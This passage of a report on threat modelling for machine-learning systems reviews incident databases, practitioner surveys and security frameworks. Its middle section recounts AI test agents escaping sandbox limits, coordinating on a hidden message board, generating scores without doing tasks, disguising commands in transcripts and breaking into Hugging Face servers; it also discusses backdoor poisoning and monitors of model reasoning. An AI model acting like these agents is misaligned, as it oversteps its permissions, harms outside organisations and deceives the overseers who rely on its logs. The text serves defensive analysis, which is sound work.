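In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, an early attempt to study the incident record as a whole, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed 89 attack scenarios that they described as real-world: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from research papers. Such a count depends heavily on what it includes.

The 60 incidents came from a search of the database for the word "attack", with duplicates removed. Only 13 of them involved any method listed in ATLAS or in MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, and these came down to eight distinct records. The eight include a plausible case of evasion, in which poachers got past a South African game park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. Fraudsters cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million, using machine learning as a tool rather than attacking it. A military drone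 may have attacked soldiers in Libya without human control. Thieves took $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, by exploiting a flaw in ordinary program code. Two more records concern experiments on Tesla's Autopilot and seem to describe the same research.

The study mapped the steps of only 37 of the 89 scenarios. The most common tactic, preparing an attack by methods such as building a copy of the target model, appeared 30 times. That is about four-fifths of the mapped scenarios but only a third of the full set.

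At least 19 of the 37 were also researchers' work: all 14 papers, the two Autopilot records, and three ATLAS cases in which teams from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the University of California, Berkeley attacked systems to test them. Machine-learning security researchers naturally prepare attacks on models, so that tactic is common partly because of who wrote the reports.

The study also examined 854 code repositories, nearly all of them machine-learning projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. Tidjon and Khomh searched the projects' discussion threads for security terms and followed the links they found, which led them to 226 numbered vulnerabilities from 20 repositories. TensorFlow, a widely used library for training models, was among the worst affected. The most frequent flaws let an attacker crash a program or write beyond the memory set aside for it, and both kinds of flaw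 are much older than machine learning.

The other 834 repositories are not necessarily safer. In this search, a well-run project that records every flaw would look less secure than one whose developers never discuss security.

### The ATLAS collection today

ATLAS has grown since then. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 case studies as of September 2025, and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, put the total at 57 in August 2026.

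Much of the growth came from an effort to find cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, including banks, security firms and Microsoft, that contributed more than 20 case studies. The project also made submissions easier, moved ATLAS to monthly releases and started a series of rapid reports on new incidents. These changes raise *p* in the formula above, so the larger collection doesn't show that attacks have become more common.

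EC-Council calls all 57 cases "real-world", a description that can cover a researcher's test of a commercial product as well as a crime. ATLAS grades the evidence for each attack technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mark stronger evidence. In the July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates using journal articles to learn about a target as "Feasible" and gathering publicly available models and data as "Realized". An analyst can use these labels to decide which threats to examine first. They don't show what share of the case studies were real attacks, because they apply to techniques, and a technique keeps the same label whether criminals have used it once or every day.

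### Steps that a conventional analysis would catch

Individual cases are more useful than totals for judging a threat-modelling method, because an analyst can go through them step by step. In one ATLAS case that Tidjon and Khomh describe, a Microsoft team attacked the company's own Azure machine-learning service. The team read Microsoft's publications about its models, entered the internal network with valid accounts, and found the training data and the model file. It used these to prepare misleading inputs, which it sent to the live service through an exposed interface.

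A conventional threat model would have covered the middle step of this attack, a routine access control failure that let someone with an ordinary account reach a valuable file. It probably wouldn't have covered the reason the file mattered so much. An analyst who thought only of theft would worry about a competitor running the model, not about an intruder studying it and coming back with inputs it gets wrong.

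#### A fake model that carried malware

In spring 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of a small open OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Anyone who ran the fake model's loading program on Windows downloaded software that stole information from their computer.

STRIDE classifies the first step, a stranger posing as OpenAI, as spoofing, and the usual response is to check who published a file before running it. The next step is easier to miss because an analyst who draws a downloaded model as stored data won't check it for elevation of privilege, even though loading a model can run code. Tidjon and Khomh list pickle, a common Python format for saving models, among the most serious sources of vulnerabilities for this reason. The diagram should show the loading program separately, with a trust boundary between it and the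 rest of the computer.

The attacker in this case did not need to poison any weights, which fits Microsoft's view that the software around a model is the easier target. But the incident record would look much the same if poisoned weights were also in circulation, because a backdoor in the weights does nothing until someone supplies the trigger, whereas malware used for theft leaves files and network traffic that a security company can find.

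#### A copied translation service

Researchers at Berkeley used distillation to copy commercial translation services, and their copies came close to the quality of the originals. They then used the copies to find inputs that would cause errors. Some of these inputs made the public websites of Google Translate and Systran drop sentences from their translations.

Here a conventional analyst would have noticed that one customer could send an enormous number of requests, but would probably have treated this as a denial-of-service risk and set a limit only to keep the website running. That limit may be far too high to prevent copying, because the analyst would have missed that every correct answer gives away a little of the asset.

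This research shows that the attack worked on products the public was using, which the laboratory experiments on digits and small photographs could not show. Because it was done at a university, it is not evidence that competitors copy models in the same way.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, though no person had told them to. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI and outside investigators published long reports on it in August.

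The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a known flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internal service with direct internet access.

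The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so some were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Those that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and the forbidden access |
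| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | After heavy agent activity crashes Artifactory, OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator control of it and takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
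| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI works out that its own agents were probably responsible |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

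METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

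#### What the agents were after

According to an early account, a July article in Fortune (2026), the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis thought the agent had been mapping what it could do, with some caution, and had not been trying to break things.

METR concludes instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had never included that check in its version of the test, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

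In a threat model, the agents' goal determines which assets need protecting. An analyst who expected agents to steal answers would have restricted access to the answers, which these agents already had. The scoring program and any record that might reveal how an agent had passed were more attractive targets.

### Listing the model as an attacker

Conventional analysis would have found several of the weaknesses. A data flow diagram would have shown that the agents could write to Artifactory and that Artifactory could reach the internet, which made it a possible route across the boundary. Another weakness was that many agents shared one set of credentials. Like Hernan and colleagues, OpenAI warns that a team can miss an attack if it assesses each weakness separately.

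The analysis would more likely have missed who would use that route. Threat models usually put the protected system in the middle of the diagram and the attackers outside it. At OpenAI the agents were inside, and the attack began when they pursued an assigned task by means that nobody wanted. An analyst who checked only flows across boundaries would also have assumed that separate test runs had no reason to cooperate.

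A sandbox only works against an attacker of roughly the strength its designers had in mind. OpenAI put its agents in sandboxes, as engineers have long done with software they don't trust, and designed them to control unauthorised network traffic. But these agents found previously unknown flaws, passed them on, and built on one another's work for days. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds linearly.

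The ordinary scheme of goal, knowledge and capabilities can describe such an attacker:

- Its goal is whatever its training or instructions reward, which may differ from what its owner wants.
- Its knowledge includes everything in its environment, along with public documents about the test and anything that other agents have left behind.
- Its capabilities are the tools and permissions its owner gave it, plus any more that it can obtain with them.

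OpenAI traces part of the agents' goal to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to access and copy the original, and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as training went on. Anyone building a threat model for an agent should therefore ask what behaviour its developer rewarded, which a data-flow diagram does not show.

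The agents were also vulnerable to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, although no attacker wrote this message. A conventional analyst would have checked whether outsiders could write to the board, but might well have trusted internal messages.

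#### Does this apply to other companies?

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent and did not intend to release it. In the company's preliminary experiments after the incident, its agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers use. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and the result covers one kind of misbehaviour on one test.

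The insurer's assistant is much less capable of breaking into another company, but it can do harm without breaking in because the insurer has already connected it to the payment system. If the insurer rewards the assistant for closing claims quickly, it may approve doubtful small payments or tell confused customers that nothing more can be done, since both close claims. Neither involves an outside attacker or a stolen permission. The insurer can treat the assistant like an employee who might cut corners, by capping its daily payments and having a sample of closed claims checked independently. The assistant must not be able to edit the records that the checkers use.

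OpenAI recommends several independent controls, so that an agent that gets past one still faces the others. It also now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during its more advanced tests. It believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its ability to detect such behaviour after studying the incident.

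### How far to trust the accounts

The OpenAI case also shows how incidents go unreported. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem in May and June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on them. The people who led the response on 5 July did not realise that agents had been communicating. OpenAI did not describe these earlier episodes publicly until August. If the agents had never reached another company, outsiders might not have heard about the episodes.

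Even after the break-in, neither company knew everything that had happened. Hugging Face knew that somebody had entered its systems. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them, and its investigation had also found OpenAI's server name. If the companies had not shared this information, incident databases might have recorded the case as a break-in by an unknown attacker.

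The public account then changed as the investigation continued. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and updated it on 29 July and 26 August. It also presented new details at a security conference on 5 August, as Fortune (2026) noted when the full reports came out. A database entry written in July would have missed much of what the public learned later.

METR's report is a limited outside check on some of this. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 agents' transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They examined almost nothing from before 7 July, and it was not their job to confirm OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except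 where the text notes otherwise. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions on wording and redaction.

The agents were another source of error. They tried to alter their own transcripts to deceive the scoring program, and METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, an agent had disguised a command it ran. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may concern different logs. Either way, investigators need a record that the agent cannot write to, which is the usual defence against repudiation in STRIDE.

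### From cases to frequency

One reliable case refutes the claim that something can't happen. After July 2026, a company that lets agents run code can't justify leaving them off its list of possible attackers by saying that no agent has ever attacked anyone. The same case does little to show how likely an attack is, because estimating a rate requires counting all the occasions on which the attack could have happened as well as those on which it did.

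There is nearly such a count for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority, and some agents that found the board refused to take part. Participation could rise with the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning an agent did. Even a precise percentage would therefore describe only that test and those models, not how often a customer's agent misbehaves.

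The insurer can use the databases for examples of what to look for and estimate the rate from its own letters. If staff check *n* letters chosen at random and find no injection, they can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. At that confidence level, a clean sample of 300 letters would rule out a rate of 1 in 100, while ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 letters, or 15 days' post. This works only if staff can recognise an injection. They would have to examine the text that the assistant receives, since hidden white text would not show in print.

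## Interviews and surveys of practitioners

Incident databases miss attacks that companies don't disclose. To try to fill this gap, researchers have asked the people who build and protect machine-learning systems what they have seen, what worries them and how much of their systems an outsider can access.

### The studies and their samples

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an early study from Microsoft, is based on interviews with staff at 28 organisations. At each one, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

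For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people to draw one of their own machine-learning projects on a digital whiteboard and talk through possible security threats. The interviewers then described particular attacks and asked how each might work against that project.

Two anonymous questionnaires reached more people. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked which attacks practitioners had encountered and which they considered relevant. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked how much access outsiders had to practitioners' data and models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a group of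 professionals and a group of students.

| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 of them with over 1,000 employees | Organisations with fairly mature machine learning, 22 of them in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity | Published February 2020 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at European firms with under 200 staff | Start-up databases, LinkedIn, email and personal contacts | April–July 2019 (doubtful) |
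| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | 139 practitioners | Personal contacts and direct messages in online communities | Published 2022 |
| Grosse and colleagues (2023) | 271 practitioners | Personal contacts, social media and online communities | 21 April–6 July 2023 |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals and 15 students | A 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, an alumni message board and campus posters | Published February 2026 |

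Bieringer and colleagues date their interviews to 2019 but also explain that COVID-19 forced them online, so the year is probably a mistake.

*I Never Thought about Securing my Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of security and privacy awareness. In later papers, Kakkad and colleagues give the number of participants as 72 and Grosse and colleagues give it as 83, but both report that awareness was low.

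Who agreed to take part probably affected the answers. Two multinationals declined to take part in Bieringer and colleagues' study after internal risk assessments. Nine people looked at the 2022 questionnaire and declined because they knew too little about the subject, had never come across it or thought it irrelevant to their work. If many others declined for these reasons without saying so, the survey overstates how much practitioners know and care about these attacks. The 2023 survey has a reported margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and the survey didn't use one.

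### Security as someone else's job

All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. The paper is inconsistent about how many lacked the right tools, giving 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another.

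Many of the security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow had already been tested against these attacks, because large companies publish the libraries. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to deal with the problem. Bieringer and colleagues heard similar answers at much smaller firms, where four of the 15 participants placed the responsibility elsewhere. One thought the client was the main weak point, and another called the problem a concern for other teams.

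These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary software, where a supplier can fix a bug for every customer at once, but not for weaknesses that come from a customer's own data. The publisher of a machine-learning library has no way of knowing that the insurer labels uninvestigated claims as genuine, so it can't protect the insurer from a fraud ring that exploits the practice.

Some practitioners considered other problems more urgent. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that phishing and malware were the main threats, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about security challenges before naming any attacks. They counted 35 mentions of conventional security problems and 21 of attacks specific to machine learning. These priorities are easy to defend, since the incident record also contains many conventional break-ins.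 But seven of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models at all.

### Expecting every attacker to break in

Bieringer and colleagues came closest to observing threat modelling, since their interview participants drew a system and looked for threats to it. Many participants confused attacks on a model with conventional break-ins. Asked about membership inference, a participant at a healthcare company said it could happen only if someone logged in to the company's computers. Another thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although the data came from users' uploads. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module.

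These interviews support the earlier prediction that conventional analysts would overlook attacks that break no rule. The interviewees knew about machine learning and were looking at a diagram of their own system, yet several still pictured an intruder getting past access controls. The interviewers did not ask anyone to use STRIDE, so this is not a direct test of it.

However, some of these answers may have been right. When asked about evasion, one participant replied that an attacker would need to know which keys the company used. Bieringer and colleagues treat this as a shift from machine-learning security to ordinary security, but if nobody can submit an input without a key, stealing one is the first step in an evasion attack.

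Participants also overlooked defences they already had. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a conventional defence such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned something that would hinder an attack on the model, often without seeing it as security. Several, for example, had people checking data or results, but only to improve quality. A company that doesn't realise its reviewers are also a defence might replace them to save money.

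Most participants described a whole workflow, often with several models feeding into one another, whereas academic papers usually study one model alone. Such a description is a good starting point for a data flow diagram, but participants who gave one did not always identify specific threats. One said "It's like everywhere" when trying to describe where attacks might come from.

### Attacks feared and attacks met

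Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation to pick the one attack that would hurt it most. Poisoning was the most common answer, with ten picks, and model stealing had six. The published counts add up to 29 for 28 organisations, so at least one count is wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within a day of its release because Twitter users had fed it abusive messages. No organisation chose attacks through the supply chain or through flaws in other software, although the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face later reached its victims by that kind of route.

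Poisoning also ranked first in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues. They included an invented attack, in which training data deletes the model, to check whether participants would call anything relevant. Participants rated it well below the real attacks. Those who dismissed a real attack usually gave a reason specific to their own system. The most common reasons were that outsiders had no access to the training data (for poisoning) or to the inputs (for evasion).

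Far fewer people had met an attack. Asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, 24 of the 139 participants said yes. Their descriptions varied widely:

| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Conventional attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Intent was clearer in one of the poisoning cases, where employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Threat models limited to outsiders would not cover such workers.

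An anonymous survey can capture attacks that are missing from incident databases because victims did not want to disclose them publicly. But participants who never noticed an attack would have answered no, so 3.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many practitioners' systems have been attacked. The sample also included up to 35 academics with no industry experience, which could have lowered the figure further.

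Practitioners described unsophisticated attackers. One participant in the 2022 survey had seen users test different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then share their findings. Bieringer and colleagues heard about "common criminals" who committed semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for this. The insurer should expect similar attempts through its claim form.

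### Does knowledge raise concern?

In the 2022 survey, the 40 people who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 respondents did. They were not significantly more worried about an invented attack, which suggests that they could tell plausible threats from implausible ones. Their organisations also had more safeguards, such as documentation and incident-response plans. Grosse and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since people who are already worried have a reason to learn more.

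Other studies found weaker or different links. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, people who developed models had higher awareness scores than those who only applied them, but Grosse and colleagues could not confirm this. The awareness score used by Boenisch and colleagues also covered privacy and ordinary security, so the two surveys measured different things. Among the 15 people interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues, training did not seem to matter. One participant who reported no security education correctly explained how to copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results.

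Kakkad and colleagues tested five hypotheses about professionals. The first was about the link between background and concern, and the second was about capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden code.

| Hypothesis | Published verdict | Evidence from the 12 professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Background in security, machine learning or privacy affects concern about attacks | Supported for security, and for education in privacy | Statistical tests |
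| Professionals learn about these attacks through capture-the-flag contests | Not supported | Nobody mentioned the contests |
| Companies' policies follow good security practice against these attacks | Not supported | Five had met vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects |
| Non-technical factors matter in adopting defences | Consistent | They rated ethics highest, then convenience, then money |
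| Technical factors matter in adopting defences | Consistent | About two-thirds expected the largest effect to be on accuracy |

The last two hypotheses were almost certain to be supported, because people rarely rate ethics or accuracy as unimportant. Testing the third required evidence about companies' policies, and even well-run projects can have vulnerabilities.

The first verdict is based on a miscalculation. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a pattern at least as unusual as the observed one if background and concern were unrelated. The test adds the probability of the observed table of answers to those of every other possible table that is no more likely. They calculated only the probability of the observed table, which can be tiny even when nothing unusual has happened. Completing the test with their published tables gives much higher probabilities,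 none below the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Background | Published value | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

One of the seven participants with a security education called security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without one. The study therefore provides no good evidence that a security background raises concern, though with 12 participants it could easily have missed a real effect.

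The 15 students tried two capture-the-flag puzzles. Twelve solved the first, but nobody solved the second, which was to poison a shop's chatbot within 15 minutes. Kakkad and colleagues report that whether students liked learning this way was linked to their field of study but not to previous experience of such contests. The link to field of study comes from the same incomplete calculation. After the puzzles, more students agreed that machine learning and security were connected.

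### How much access attackers have

Critics had argued that academic research assumes unrealistic attackers, but nobody had measured how much access real systems allow. For their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues listed what six well-studied attacks require, then asked practitioners whether a third party could access their training data or weights, submit inputs or see outputs. Of the 271 participants, 201 completed the questionnaire.

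The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, only let outsiders submit inputs and see the results. Another 25.1% gave them no access. The next table shows how many participants reported the access each attack needs, with evasion split into its two forms.

| Attack | What the outsider needs | Participants reporting this access |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, white-box | Weights, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
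| Backdoor | Training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Property inference (learning general facts about the training data) | Weights | 4.8% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Evasion, black-box | A way to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |

Each of the six attacks was therefore possible against some systems, but those that need the weights or the training data had far fewer potential targets. For example, few of these practitioners' systems would let an outsider calculate gradients from the weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

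The low figures for poisoning and backdoors cover only direct access to a company's finished dataset. More than half of the participants who kept that dataset closed did not rule out that some of its data came from public sources, and one in ten took over 75% of it from such sources. An attacker could alter public data before the company collected it. Of all participants, 48.1% also fine-tuned models made by somebody else, which could already contain a backdoor.

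#### How many queries, and how much poison?

Grosse and colleagues also compared the amount of access. They took the figures for research papers from published reviews of each attack.

| Queries an outsider can send | Participants | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
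| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of participants did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on mid-range numbers of queries, while real systems allow either very few or unlimited queries.

This mismatch matters less than it appears from the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit. In total, about 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, and up to 44% might be exposed to an attack that needed only a few. Attacks that need fewer queries would therefore threaten more systems, but existing attacks already threaten a substantial minority.

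The gap was wider for poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers in one review, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacks altered 10% to 30%. Yet 30.3% of participants used no public data, and another 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Even when a company takes a fifth of its data from the web, no single attacker controls that entire fifth.

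This criticism applies more to the older poisoning papers than to the recent work that planted backdoors in language models with 250 documents. A fixed number of documents may not work equally well against the small models that many participants had. More than half of the participants reported inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features, such as the fields on a form. With so few features, these models may be harder to fool with slight alterations than the image classifiers in academic papers. This would give the insurer little protection, because fraudsters can make large changes.

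#### What the access figures leave out

The questionnaire classed clients, like employees, as people within the company, while the published figures include only third parties. The insurer's claimants and brokers are its clients, so a survey response from the insurer might have made its classifier look inaccessible to the people most likely to attack it.

Grosse and colleagues also caution that participants could report only the channels they knew about. The staff who built OpenAI's sandboxes might well have answered that the agents inside had no internet access. They had intended this, but the agents did have access.

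Grosse and colleagues found no link between knowledge of AI security and any of the access measures. They tested 56 possible relationships, using a strict significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. However, people with more knowledge of AI in general, and companies with more mature AI projects, used less public data. A likely explanation for the lack of a link with security knowledge is that the product usually determines the access. For example, an insurer has to accept claims from strangers however much its engineers know about evasion.

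### Language models and agents

The 2023 survey excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and its questions about training data and weights suit companies that build their own models. Someone who connects another company's language model to a payment system needs to answer different questions, such as who can write the text the model reads and what the model can do without approval.

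Newer research has begun to examine how practitioners use language models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on 25 interviews with staff at security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for attacks. Participants brainstormed uses for language models, drew flowcharts and judged the models' impact and feasibility. The paper compares itself with six earlier studies of AI in these centres, only two of which covered generative AI, each at a single organisation. All 25 participants had already used language models, so the interviews can't show how common such use is. They also concern models as tools for defenders, not how a company protects its own models.

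*ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes using a language model to help write threat models for applications built on language models, and to keep them current. The researchers, who worked with industry, wrote that nobody had empirically tested threat modelling methods for such applications in industrial settings. They also found existing tools, including Microsoft's, poorly suited to the job because they require a lot of manual work and security expertise and do not cover threats specific to language models. The researchers had a reason to emphasise these shortcomings because they were proposing an alternative, which they presented as a vision rather than a tested product.

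Kakkad and colleagues asked professionals how much each STRIDE threat concerned them in machine learning. Information disclosure and tampering ranked highest, while denial of service and elevation of privilege ranked lowest. This ranking is worrying for anyone who deploys agents. It makes some sense for a classifier that only produces a score, but much less for an agent such as the insurer's assistant, which can approve payments.

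## What the framework texts require

Few of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. A published framework could give the others a starting point, but the main frameworks serve different purposes. Some catalogue attacks, some describe how an organisation should manage risk, and some list what developers and operators have to do.

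| Framework | Type | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue | Attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies |
| OWASP's Top 10 lists for language models and agents | Catalogue | The kinds of weakness that OWASP considers most important |
| NIST's adversarial machine-learning taxonomy (2025) | Catalogue | Definitions of attacks and of the defences against them |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Management process | Activities under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage |
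| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | Management process | Requirements for an organisation's AI policies, responsibilities and reviews |
| UK Code of Practice (January 2025) | List of requirements | Baseline security principles for AI systems |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (December 2025) | List of requirements | 13 principles, divided into numbered provisions |

A catalogue would help the insurer's analyst identify what can go wrong, since it describes poisoning and membership inference. A management process would have the insurer put somebody in charge of the classifier and review its risks regularly, but that person might still not know that a broker can learn about past claims from fraud scores. A list of requirements specifies measures for the insurer to take, such as limiting what the assistant can access.

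A framework's type also affects what a company means when it says it uses one. ATLAS lists attacks and sets no requirements to comply with, so a company that uses it may have built its whole threat model around it or looked up one technique. A claim to meet ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 304 223 is more definite, and an outsider could check it.

Catalogues need frequent revision. Vassilev and colleagues published their taxonomy in March 2025, and NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately.

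### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is also working on two more practical sets of guidance. One, the Cyber AI Profile, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes for any organisation, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published on 16 December 2025, has three focus areas. Only one, securing the components of AI systems, concerns attacks on an organisation's own models. The others are using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

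The other set consists of control overlays, each of which adapts the security controls in NIST's existing catalogue, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays: for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The insurer would probably need the predictive overlay for its classifier and the single-agent overlay for its assistant.

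Both projects are late. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a NIST manager expected the profile and a draft of the predictive overlay that summer, the agent overlay by early autumn, and final guidance by 2027. In late 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the profile as "Reviewing Comments". NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) puts the number of comments at more than 1,400. The overlays page, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026.

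An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the Cyber AI Profile is now called the Cyber SI Profile, though it covers the same subject.

The profile is still a preliminary draft, so a company that claims to follow it can only mean that draft. Even the finished guidance will leave organisations a lot of choice, because NIST invites them to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the overlays as they find relevant.

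### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 31 January, after asking for views the previous summer. DSIT planned to submit the Code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard, then update the Code to match.

ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025. It then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries and adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Adoption raised the text's status among standards but did not make it law. The definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which reflects the text's origin.

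ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system. It also says the standard will lower compliance costs for businesses, but gives no figures.

The standard assigns most of its duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt models and systems, system operators run them, and data custodians control the data. One organisation can belong to all three. The insurer, for example, develops and operates its classifier and controls the claims data. It also operates the assistant and probably counts as one of its developers, because it built a system around another company's model.

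### Thirteen principles and four verbs

The 13 principles follow an AI system through five phases, and each principle contains several provisions. Counting sub-provisions, there are 72.

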